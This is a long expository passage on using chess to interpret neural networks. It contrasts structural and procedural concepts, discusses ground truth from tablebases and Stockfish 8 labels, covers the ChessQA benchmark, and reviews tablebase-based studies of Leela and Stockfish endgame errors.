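# Chess as a test bed for interpreting neural networks: structural and procedural concepts

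## Two kinds of chess knowledge and the networks that may hold them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Chess is a common test bed for this work. Its rules are exact, players have spent centuries naming its ideas, and computed endgame tablebases give the result under perfect play for every position with few enough pieces, so researchers can often check whether a network has learned a particular chess idea. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They could predict a wide range of human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network, although it had not been trained on any human games.

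Most of the concepts on their list are structural, meaning that they describe how the pieces are arranged at one moment. Examples include a passed pawn, a pair of bishops, and a pin (where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). A procedural concept is knowledge of how to work towards a result over several moves, such as how to win with a king and a pawn against a lone king. Good players need both kinds. A network that plays well might have both, or it might have many structural concepts but use something quite unlike a human procedure in place of procedural ones. This division is convenient for sorting the evidence, but it is not an agreed taxonomy, and some researchers speak of "static" and "dynamic" concepts instead.

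### One ending, two results

Chess players name squares by file (the columns, a to h from White's left) and rank (the rows, 1 to 8 from White's side). Consider a position with only three pieces: a White king on e5, a White pawn on e4 and a Black king on e7. White wins easily if the pawn reaches the eighth rank and becomes a queen, but cannot win otherwise.

The pawn is passed, meaning that no enemy pawn stands ahead of it on its own file or adjacent files. This is true whoever moves next, but the result of the game depends on whose turn it is. White wins if Black is to move, and the position is a draw if White is to move.

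Kings may not stand on adjacent squares. Here they face each other with only e6 between them, so each bars the other from going forward, and whoever has to move must give way. Players call this the opposition, and say that the side *not* to move has it. What White gains from the opposition is access to d6, e6 or f6. These are the key squares for a pawn on e4: once the White king stands on any one of them, White can force the pawn through against any defence, whoever is to move. (A pawn further up the board has more key squares, and a pawn on the edge has fewer.)

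When Black must move, White's king can advance. It goes to f6 if Black's king goes to d7, to d6 if Black's goes to f7, and to e6 if Black's drops back to the eighth rank. When White must move, its king blocks the pawn and has four legal moves, to d5, f5, d4 and f4. Black answers each by putting its king on the same file with one square between the kings, so White faces the same problem again. A player is in zugzwang when having to move makes their position worse. Players call this position mutual zugzwang, because having to move would turn White's win into a draw or Black's draw into a loss.

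The opposition is only a means of reaching the key squares, and it sometimes fails. With the White king on e4, the pawn on e5, the Black king on e6 and Black to move, White has the opposition, but the White king is behind its pawn and the game is a draw. A common rule of thumb covers this case: if the pawn is not on the edge of the board, White wins when at least two of three conditions hold. The king is in front of the pawn, White has the opposition, and the king is on the sixth rank. In the original position, the king is in front of the pawn but not on the sixth rank, so the result depends on who has the opposition, and therefore on whose turn it is.

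Someone who has learned this rule can give the right result at a glance without being able to play the ending. In the winning version, play might continue with Black's king going to d7, White's to f6, and Black's to d8. White then pushes the pawn to e5, and Black's king goes to e8. White is still winning, with the king on a key square, but must now play the king to e6. Pushing the pawn to e6 looks just as natural, and a player who knows the position is won could still choose it, but it only draws. Black's king goes to f8, the pawn gives check on e7, and the king returns to e8. White must then either abandon the pawn or play the king to e6, which is stalemate because Black has no legal move.

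### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle used chess as an example when he first drew the modern form of this distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent doesn't. He imagined the clever player teaching the opponent every rule and tactical maxim he could think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would raise the same problem, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a stock of facts, however large.

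According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, some philosophers still hold that know-how is knowledge of facts, provided that a person represents the facts in a practical way. One version compares such a representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already carry out. Psychologists took up Ryle's distinction as one between declarative knowledge (facts and events) and procedural knowledge (skills). Their usual evidence is a patient known as HM, who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, yet over ten trials got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But HM needed fresh verbal instructions at the start of each trial before he could do the task, and critics take that to mean that his skill had a declarative part.

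Computer models of the mind give procedural knowledge a definite form. In ACT-R, a well-known example, a procedure is a set of if-then statements called production rules, each of which fires when its condition matches what is currently in declarative memory. Several rules may match at once and compete, and the winning rule either reaches the goal or creates new items in memory that trigger further rules (*Understanding ACT-R*, 2013). Practice turns explicit instructions into such rules. In the standard account, developed by the psychologists Paul Fitts and John Anderson, a learner starts with strategies he can state and ends with routines that run automatically (Conway-Smith, *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, 2026).

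A production rule also shows why structure and procedure are hard to separate, since its "if" half is a recognised arrangement. Part of the technique in the king-and-pawn ending is roughly the rule "if the kings stand in opposition and the opponent steps to one side, go forward on the other." A player must recognise the opposition to apply this rule.

Research on human players supports this. Chase and Simon found that when masters rebuilt a position, they placed the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. They explained the difference by "chunks", small patterns that players learn through practice. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes the theory's further claim that some chunks come with information, such as which moves are likely to be good in that type of position. The same article cites a finding that players who specialised in certain openings did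 better on positions from those openings than on others, by about one standard deviation in skill, both in recalling the position and in finding the best move. Connors and Campitelli (2014), in *Expertise and the representation of space*, also describe the stored patterns as tied to typical decisions and strategies. So if a network turns out to represent the opposition, it will still be unclear whether that representation merely describes the position or triggers a move.

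### What the networks compute

Most of the networks in this literature take a position and return two things. The policy output is a probability for each possible move, and the value output is a prediction of the game's result. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues,

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(**z**⁰),

where **z**⁰ is the position written as an array of numbers, **p** the policy and *v* the value. Between input and output the network works in layers, each of which transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced. Those intermediate numbers are the activations. AlphaZero has 20 such layers, and each yields 256 numbers for every square of the board, 16,384 in all.

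A network can play chess directly, by taking the move with the highest policy probability, but more often it guides a tree search. In the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero uses, the program repeatedly follows promising moves from the current position, evaluates the position it reaches with the network, and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. The search makes the program much stronger. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament in which AlphaZero's policy network alone scored an Elo rating of 1777, its value network alone 1992, and the two with 400 search simulations per move 2470. (Elo is the usual rating scale; a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about three points in four.) Some of the engine's know-how is therefore in the search, and a study of the network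 alone will miss it. McGrath and colleagues left the search out because they wanted to study the "intuitive" part of the play.

These are the networks that matter most in what follows:

- AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned from self-play alone and plays with Monte Carlo tree search.
- Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and treat the 64 squares as the units of input; Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that their version of this design made the engine more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of similar size did.
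- Stockfish's network is far smaller. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), it runs on an ordinary processor fast enough to evaluate every position in Stockfish's search, which looks at many more positions than Leela's. (An older version, Stockfish 8, used a hand-written evaluation formula instead, and researchers still take concept labels from it.)
- The searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned to predict Stockfish 16's valuations of some 15 billion position-and-move pairs. It plays without any search and reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess.
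- Maia is a family of networks that predict what a human of a given rating would play, mistakes included. The largest Maia-3 model names the human's move 57.1% of the time.
- Language models trained on move lists receive only the text of the moves in order. The best known is Adam Karvonen's Chess-GPT, which, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes, represents the board internally and computes with it, although its training data contained no boards.

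AlphaZero receives every position from the point of view of the side to move, so the program turns the board round when Black is to move. The two versions of the king-and-pawn example therefore look almost identical to a person but are very different as inputs. With White to move, the player's own king is on e5 and the enemy king is on e7, while with Black to move, the player's own king appears on d2, facing an enemy king on d4 and an enemy pawn on d5. A researcher who wants two inputs that differ as little as possible would do better to keep White to move and shift the Black king from e7 to e8. The pawn is passed in both positions, but the shift turns the draw into a win because White's king can now step to e6.

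### Recogniser, verdict, plan

Someone who says that a network "understands" the king-and-pawn ending could mean at least three things. The network might have a recogniser, an internal quantity that reliably differs between positions with the opposition and positions without it. It might have a verdict, an accurate estimate of whether a position is won or drawn. Or it might represent a plan, which means that it chooses its move in the example using information about the king's later arrival on a key square and the pawn's advance after that. Researchers call this last kind of computation look-ahead.

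Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The two-out-of-three rule above, for example, evaluates a single position and contains no moves. Good play is also weak evidence of a plan. A network that recognises each new position and returns a good move for it will win the ending, and its games will look planned, even if it never represents a move beyond the next one.

The usual working definition of a concept fits recognisers and verdicts much better than plans. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Their simplest example gives 1 if the side to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "White has the opposition" and "White wins with best play" both fit this definition. A plan is a sequence of moves, so someone must first reduce it to a number, for example by recording whether White's king can force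 its way to a key square. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 yes-or-no concepts, on topics such as control of squares, king and queen safety, tactical patterns and positional structure, and a fixed rule computes each label from the board. Lists like these supply many structural labels, but labels for procedures are harder to get, which biases the comparison before anyone examines a network.

Another question is what would justify saying that a network *has* a rule such as the opposition. Ryle rejected the idea that a skilful but untaught player knows the maxims "implicitly", calling it a shuffle. The philosopher Martin Davies later developed the idea, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to present-day networks. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system knows a rule explicitly if the rule is written down in it and the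 system looks it up and uses it. Mere conformity requires only that the system's behaviour match the rule, which implies nothing about its internal structure. A system knows a rule tacitly if the rule is written nowhere in it but correctly describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour.

Conforming to a rule is weak evidence that a network has learned it, because many rules fit the same behaviour. Budding gives the example of an image classifier that might be telling cats from dogs by their ears or by their pupils. In chess, "White has the opposition, so White wins" and the two-out-of-three rule agree on both versions of the original position. They give different results when the White king stands behind its pawn, as in the drawn position with the king on e4, so a well-chosen test can separate them by behaviour alone. Further tests will rule out other candidate rules. But behaviour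 alone will not show whether the network handles all these positions with a single mechanism or with many memorised cases, and Davies's account depends on that distinction. If one internal structure underlies the network's handling of the opposition, disturbing it should change the network's play in every position where the opposition matters and in no others.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and that some probably do, but grants that philosophers disagree about whether to call this "knowledge". For chess networks, the word matters less than the demanding standard of evidence, which requires identifying a cause inside the network.

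The methods differ in how close they come to that. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept's label from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues, who used probes, state that they measure correlation, not causation. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way. All three interfere with the computation and so can test a causal claim, though the researcher must first decide where to interfere and what change to expect. A sparse feature is a unit in a learned dictionary that is active on only a few inputs. The dictionary, which can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, re-describes a network's computation in terms of many such units. With this method, nobody supplies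 the concept in advance. Monroe and colleagues trained such a dictionary on Maia-3, looked at the positions that activated each unit most, and found that many of the units corresponded to forks and pins.

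## Why chess is used and how far its ground truth reaches

To show that a network contains a concept, researchers need positions with and without the concept, and a reliable way to label them. They call these labels ground truth when they can establish them independently of the network, by rule, exhaustive solution or convention. Chess positions can be labelled this way easily and in great numbers, but some labels are much more certain than others, and the certain ones are mostly for structural concepts.

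### What chess offers

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) made an early explicit case for chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They wanted to know whether a language model tracks the situation a text describes. This is hard to check with ordinary prose because nobody has an exact record of the situation, whereas a list of chess moves leads to exactly one position.

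They trained a small model from scratch on up to 200,000 games, written in a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. They tested the model by giving it the first moves of a game followed by "f1" and checking which square it predicted next. In their example, f1 holds a White bishop with five legal destinations. If the model predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to account for the pawn there.

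The choice of destination also depends on strategy, so Toshniwal and colleagues devised a purer test of the most basic structural knowledge, where the pieces are. During training they occasionally inserted the letter of the moving piece, which let them later prompt the model with "N" and see which square it named for a knight. With the full training set, the model always named a legal starting square for the type of piece that moved next in the game, and did so 99.6% of the time for other types. With only 15,000 training games, accuracy for the type that moved next fell to 91.3%.

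Richer labels are almost as easy to produce. McGrath and colleagues used a program to compute the value of each concept in every position from 100,000 recorded games. They balanced the examples for each yes-or-no concept so that half had it, and even the rarest concept still had more than 50,000 training positions. Engine programmers had already written many of the concepts into code.

Chess is also attractive because some of the strongest networks were trained without human games. Many earlier reports of human-like concepts were about networks trained on human data, such as image classifiers whose categories people had chosen. If AlphaZero's network represents king safety, it did not learn the concept from human players. This argument does not apply to Maia, which could have learned its concepts from human players, or to the searchless transformer, which could have learned them from Stockfish.

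### The closed world

Chess is also unlike most settings where people want to interpret networks. The board contains nearly everything that matters, the rules never change, and a concept such as a passed pawn can be defined in a line of code. No program can detect sarcasm in a paragraph with the same certainty. A method might therefore succeed in chess because the labels are perfect, and fail where they are only approximate.

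McGrath and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if human concepts turn up even in AlphaZero, they are likely to turn up elsewhere. It is reasonable to expect that the concepts exist in other networks, but less clear that anyone could find them without the ready-made definitions a chess engine provides. Chess is better for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. If a method misses a concept in chess, where the labels are exact and the network clearly uses the concept, the failure is hard to blame on the labels or the network.

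The exact rules of chess also tie concepts together. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its own king and open to capture. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so a researcher cannot change whether the queen can be captured without changing something else about the position. This makes it hard to build pairs of positions that differ in only one concept.

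### What the rules determine

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, whether a king is in check, and whether a piece is pinned to its king. Anyone who programs these tests correctly will get the same answers. Many structural concepts need only a definition on top of the rules. For a passed pawn, number the files 1 to 8, count ranks from the side of the player to move, and write

*c*(**z**) = 1 if that player has a pawn on some file *f* and rank *r* such that every enemy pawn, on file *f*′ and rank *r*′, satisfies |*f*′ − *f*| > 1 or *r*′ ≤ *r*;

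*c*(**z**) = 0 otherwise.

An enemy pawn is harmless if it is at least two files away from the pawn being checked, level with that pawn, or behind it. The function needs no search or evaluation of who is winning. It runs in a tiny fraction of a second on any position, including those no one has ever played.

Researchers still have to choose how to define a concept, and their definitions differ. For McGrath and colleagues, a knight forks when it attacks two pieces worth more than itself and is not pinned. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess questions for language models, counts a fork whenever any piece attacks two or more enemy pieces. A knight attacking two bishops is therefore a fork only under the *ChessQA* definition. McGrath and colleagues' list also has no entry for queen forks.

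Some concept definitions also simplify the rules of chess. Wen and colleagues treat a pinned piece as controlling and protecting nothing. Under the actual rules, a rook pinned along a file can still move up and down that file, and a pinned piece still guards squares against the enemy king. Written descriptions can also be wrong. In McGrath and colleagues' published list, "has double pawn" is true when a file contains "one or more" pawns of a colour, which would describe almost any position with a pawn in it. This is presumably a slip for "two or more", but it shows that the code, rather than the concept's name, determines the label.

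One group of labels on that list marks whether the next move in the recorded game was a capture on a particular square. Two players could reach the same position and choose different moves, so these labels are not a function of the position and partly describe the player.

### Working backwards from the end

To say who wins, a program needs more than the rules and a definition. In small endings, tablebases settle the question by enumeration. Programmers build them by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards:

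1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark as lost every position in which the side to move is checkmated. For captures and promotions, which change the set of pieces, look up the result in tables built earlier.
3. Mark as won every position from which at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
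4. Mark as lost every position in which the side to move has a legal move, but every such move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass marks nothing new. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

The pass on which a position gets its mark gives the distance to the end.

Every win in the king-and-pawn table derives from a promotion. In one position, the White king is on f7, the pawn is on e7 and the Black king is on d7. If White is to move, the pawn becomes a queen protected by the king, and the king-and-queen table lists the resulting position as a win. If Black is to move, its king can go only to c8, c7, c6 or d6. White can promote after any of these moves, so the program marks the position as lost for Black.

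If the White king is on f6 instead, with White to move, the position is also a win, because the king can step to f7 and reach the position that is lost for Black. Promoting at once would give up the win, because the Black king would take the queen. The program can find the right move without a concept of "supporting the pawn".

Complete tables exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings but leaving out castling. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set in 2018, according to revoof's announcement on the chess website Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The tables cover about 420 trillion legal positions. With eight pieces there are about ninety times as many, and according to Lichess's February 2026 announcement *Op1*, full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". In *Tablebase suggestion*, Nordlandia (2026) asked whether they might be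 feasible by about 2030. De Man replied that the largest tables without pawns would need a computer with at least 37.2 terabytes of shared memory, at one byte per position.

Lichess has put online a partial set of eight-piece tables by Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas. It covers endings in which at least one White pawn and one Black pawn face each other on the same file, except for lopsided ones where a side has only a single pawn. Neither of the facing pawns can promote until there is a capture, which makes the calculation manageable. To solve an ordinary eight-piece ending, a program first needs tables for every ending that promotions could produce, and a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn requires 175 of them. With a facing pair, any capture leads to a seven-piece table that already exists, and if another pawn promotes, the facing pair is still there. The pair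 also has only 120 possible placements, compared with 2,256 for two pawns in general.

These tables hold 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in practice. The missing half consists mostly of endings in which no two pawns block each other, so labels sampled from the partial tables will not represent eight-piece endings as a whole.

### Results, distances and methods

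A tablebase makes it possible to define a mistake exactly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call a move a blunder if it worsens the result that the player could have forced. They applied this test to 24.6 million positions from fast online games and 880,000 from top-level tournaments, all with six pieces or fewer. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move there could worsen the result.

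Anderson and colleagues considered using an engine's evaluations instead of a tablebase but decided against it. An engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-rated move an error. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the terms "better" and "worse" cease to have any meaning in positions covered by a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues point out, however, that two moves may both keep a draw while one sets the opponent much harder problems. A coach would distinguish between these moves, but the paper's definition treats them as equal.

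Besides the result, a tablebase can give a distance, which can be measured in several ways. Depth to mate counts moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion counts moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. A third measure also stops counting at any pawn move that keeps the win, which helps a player avoid the rule that allows a draw claim after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The choice of measure doesn't change the result, but it can change which move counts as best in a won ending. For example, a player following depth to conversion may take a rook and mate two moves later, even though a check would have forced mate one move sooner.

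Tablebases do not contain a general method for playing endings. The ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov reached an ending in which Black's only drawing move, on move 66, was to retreat the bishop to the corner square h1. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this conclusively. The partial tables now confirm it at once, but they contain no explanation for it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that correct play in endings can involve "artificial" lines with counter-intuitive moves. In developing technique, people try to find a short set of ideas that gets the right result often enough. They can use a tablebase to see where those ideas fail, but they still have to come up with the ideas themselves.

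### A function for know-how

The passed-pawn function takes a position and returns 0 or 1. An equivalent function for "knows how to win this ending" cannot take a position alone, because know-how belongs to a player. It needs a strategy as an input, meaning a rule *π* that chooses White's move in every position of the ending. If *I* is the set of positions that White should win, one candidate is

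*K*(*π*, *I*) = 1 if White, playing by *π* from any position in *I*, reaches checkmate against every defence;

*K*(*π*, *I*) = 0 otherwise.

*Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) checks this using retrograde analysis with White's choices fixed in advance. The program first collects every position in which the strategy's move gives checkmate. It then adds each position where, after the strategy's move, Black has at least one legal reply and every reply leads to a position already in the collection. It repeats this step until it can add no more positions. If the collection then includes all of *I*, the strategy always wins.

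This test is stricter than counting blunders in two ways. A strategy that allows stalemate fails, because Black must have a legal reply. A strategy that never makes progress also fails. A player with a king and queen against a lone king could move the queen back and forth forever, keeping a winning position after every move, and never blunder under Anderson and colleagues' definition. The positions in that loop never enter the collection, because none of them leads to mate.

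But *K* still measures success, so in Davies's terms it tests for conformity and not for tacit knowledge. A strategy can succeed without any general idea behind it. A lookup table copied from a tablebase passes, and so does a strategy built from a few rules about the opposition and the key squares. *Computer-Assisted Proving* describes its exhaustive check as a check for strategies stored as lookup tables.

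It is also an assessment of a whole strategy, whereas most interpretability methods need a label for each position. Researchers can instead use a tablebase to label exactly whether a position is won, how far away the win is, and whether a given move preserves it. These labels are useful, but none of them identifies a technique. The list that McGrath and colleagues used does have one entry taken directly from endgame theory. It is true when a player has a passed pawn on the edge of the board and a bishop that moves on the same colour as the pawn's promotion square. Players learn this pattern because a bishop on the other colour often cannot force the pawn to promote. The label covers what a player should recognise, but not how to play afterwards.

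### Engine formulas and human judgement

No tablebase covers middlegames, so researchers have often used labels from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues took 93 labels from its hand-written evaluation formula. These fall under thirteen headings, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, pawn structure and a total score. Most have separate values for the middlegame and the endgame, and a blend of the two for positions in between.

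These labels are repeatable because the same program gives the same number every time, but what the number measures is a matter of convention. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety combines enemy attacks on squares near the king, the pawns that shelter it, and penalties such as one for standing on a side of the board with no pawns. "Space" depends on the safe squares available to knights and bishops on ranks 2 to 4 of the four central files. Strong players would recognise each idea but would not agree on these boundaries or weights. McGrath and colleagues concede that the choice of Stockfish 8 as ground truth is "in itself arbitrary", since other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would judge differently.

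The formula was also only one part of an engine. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces to its end before applying the formula, so the formula doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. If a researcher applies it directly to a position in the middle of an exchange, the total score can be badly misleading. A mismatch between a network and such a score is therefore hard to interpret. As McGrath and colleagues say of the "threats" score, the network may not compute the threats, or it may compute them and give them a different value.

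Puzzle themes and written commentary depend more openly on human judgement. A chess puzzle usually has one best move, which an engine can check, but its theme is someone's judgement of what the puzzle is about. The same sequence might illustrate a pin, a sacrifice or an attack on the king. An annotator's remark that White has "good winning chances on the queenside" is even more a matter of opinion. Such labels are valuable because many procedural ideas exist only in this form, but they are also the hardest to defend when a network fails to match them.

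### Five levels in one benchmark

ChessQA uses all of these sources except tablebases. It has 3,500 questions in 50 tasks, which Wen and colleagues group into five categories meant to follow the order in which people learn the game.

| Category | What a model must do | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | List legal moves, find checks, update the board after a series of moves | Rules, in code |
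| Motifs | Find pins, forks, skewers and similar patterns | Programmed definitions |
| Short Tactics | Give the first move of a puzzle's solution | Lichess puzzles |
| Position Judgment | Choose the right evaluation from five options | Stockfish analysis |
| Semantic | Choose the comment that fits a move | Human annotators |

ChessQA's "Structural" category tests basic competence with the rules, including tracking the board through as many as fifteen moves, so its name can mislead anyone comparing studies. Pins and forks are structural in the sense that they describe an arrangement on the board, but ChessQA puts them under "Motifs". Wen and colleagues divide that category into "static" motifs, which are visible in the current position, and "dynamic" motifs, such as a discovered check, which appear only after a move.

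No category tests procedural knowledge in the sense of carrying out a technique. Short Tactics comes closest, but its solutions have fewer than six half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). A model also gets full marks for the first move alone, which it could find without a plan.

The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning, scored 97% on Structural questions and 40% on Position Judgment, where guessing would give 20%. Those scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. It is also hard to attribute the gap to ability, because Structural answers are facts about legal moves and Position Judgment answers are an engine's numerical estimates. The average score across models was even lower on Short Tactics, at 17.4%. Puzzles have much more definite answers than evaluations do, so uncertain labels cannot explain all the difficulty.

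Wen and colleagues found that models sometimes failed because they misplaced pieces or invented them. When they added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. A wrong answer to a tactical question may therefore show only that the model misread the board.

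## Endgame play checked against solved positions

A tablebase shows whether each move an engine makes preserves a theoretical win or draw, though it cannot label procedural knowledge. Researchers have used tablebases to check endgame play on millions of positions without looking inside the network. Anyone who has mastered an ending should be able to play it, so these tests are directly relevant to procedural knowledge. It is harder to infer from good moves that an engine has learned a method.

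### Early networks and the king-and-pawn ending

In 1998 Guy Haworth and M. Velliste trained small neural networks to judge whether White could win with a king and pawn against a lone king. Each network took 32 numbers describing a position, including the rank and file of each piece, the distances between pieces, whether the pawn could outrun the Black king, and a rough indicator of the opposition, based on whether the kings stood an even number of ranks and files apart. The inputs already encoded the main structural concepts, so the networks only had to learn how to combine them. Haworth returned to the subject in *Chess endgame news* (2019), presenting it as a challenge for neural nets.

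For positions with White to move, Haworth and Velliste trained the networks on 125 examples and tested them on 125 others. Test accuracy was between 74% and 82%, which is poor because answering "win" every time would be right in 76.5% of all such positions. However, the sets included borderline cases from textbooks and may have been harder than average. With Black to move, the networks scored 82% to 90%, compared with 58.4% for always answering "win".

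The networks did much better when trained on whole tables. One with 1,233 weights learned the 20,643 White-to-move positions with a pawn on the edge of the board and misjudged only 51. No positions were held out for testing, so this shows how well a small network can summarise a table, not how well it would handle new positions. In 42 of the 51 errors, the game's result depended on whose turn it was. Several errors involved a pawn on its starting square, from which it can advance two squares. In these positions the Black king cannot step onto b3 because the pawn guards that square, and if the king goes round, the pawn escapes to a4. The inputs included the two-square advance only in the count of moves the pawn needed to promote, and none described the rule against moving into check.

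These networks only gave verdicts. Haworth and Velliste left open how well they would do if a program used them to choose moves.

### Leela's moves, one at a time

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero's choice of moves directly. She used every distinct position from three endings with three pieces and six with four where the choice of move could change the result. She added a 1% sample from one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Leela chose one move in each position, and a move that worsened the result counted as a mistake, as in Anderson and colleagues' study of blunders.

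Haque compared two snapshots from the same training run. The early one came after 60 updates from random play, and the strong one was the best of the run up to May 2021. The early network was also somewhat smaller, so the two differ in size as well as training. Each played first by raw policy, taking the move with the highest policy probability, and then with a tree search of 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations. The rates below pool her counts for each number of pieces.

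| Endings | Network | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (54,031 positions) | Early | 1.05% | 0.02% | 0 |
| | Strong | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces (20.6 million) | Early | 9.99% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| | Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces (830,716) | Strong | 1.86% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

The early network had barely begun to learn, yet it preserved the result in nine out of ten four-piece positions, so 90% accuracy on this test means little. The strong network's raw policy is far more accurate. In the king-and-pawn ending, it made five mistakes in 8,596 positions, compared with 390 for the early network. Across the four-piece endings, it also made fewer mistakes without search than the early network made with 1,600 simulations. Much of Leela's ability in these endings is therefore in the trained network, though search removes most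 of the remaining errors.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the comparison to Stockfish in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). They set both engines to a rating of 2850, so their figures may not describe either at full strength. They refer to both engines' "raw policy", although Stockfish's network is an evaluation function. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most five-piece endings, while Leela did better in most four-piece endings. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' errors in the four-piece endings where the researchers tried it.

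These rates cannot be combined with Haque's because the engine version, settings and selection of positions all differed. Her strong network made no mistakes with a king and queen against a lone king, while the Leela that Sadmine and colleagues tested threw away 173 of 18,081 wins in the same ending. A statement about Leela's play in an ending therefore needs to specify the version and settings.

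### Where the mistakes occur

Haque sorted positions by "decision depth", which for a won position is the distance to mate and for a drawn one is the longest distance to mate after a losing move. Leela's raw policy made mistakes most often at depths with few positions, even when the win was short. A player with a general method for an ending would have no reason to do worse at an uncommon depth, but a player relying on familiar patterns would. However, Haque counted positions in the tablebase, not in the games Leela trained on, so the link with familiarity remains a guess.

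The first move of a long win is not necessarily hard to find. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 half-moves. In that position, two of White's king moves keep the win, one draws and one loses, and the raw policy chose a winning move.

With 400 simulations, the errors no longer tracked the number of positions at each depth. Most of those left were in deeper positions, though Haque found no simple relation with depth. The reason for them lies in how the search divides its effort. At each step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

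*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where *U*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *s* is the position, *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average of the network's value outputs for the positions reached through it. As *N* grows, *U* shrinks and the choice depends mostly on *Q*. The search can therefore correct the policy's mistakes when the value outputs are accurate, but inaccurate value outputs can make it reject a good move that the policy favored.

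One of Haque's examples has a White king on a3, a White pawn on d2, a Black king on b1 and a Black pawn on g7, with White to move. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The raw policy chose the pawn move, but all three searches chose the king move. After the pawn move, both pawns promote to queens. White then drives the Black king to d1 with a series of checks, and a final check from a1 wins the queen behind it on g1. The value output rated positions along this line close to a draw until just before that last check. The search reached those positions after about 2,200 simulations and switched to the pawn move by 2,700.

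The policy gave the pawn move a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, so its preference for the pawn move is weak evidence that it had captured something the search missed. Positions in which the raw policy was right and every search was wrong are also very rare. Haque found 19 in the four-piece endings and 27 in the five-piece sample.

Looking for a more recognisable type of error, Sadmine and colleagues took won positions in which Black had only a king and a pawn, and checked whether White was attacking the pawn, since human players rarely miss the chance to take it. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it got right. For Leela, the figures were 51% and 58%. Leela made over four times as many mistakes as Stockfish in this ending, so more of its mistakes involved an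 attacked pawn, about 5,400 compared with about 2,100. Sadmine and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the last pawn is under attack. The percentages don't support that conclusion for this ending, because they measure what share of each engine's errors involved an attacked pawn, not how often the engine fails to deal with one.

### What a fixed network can express

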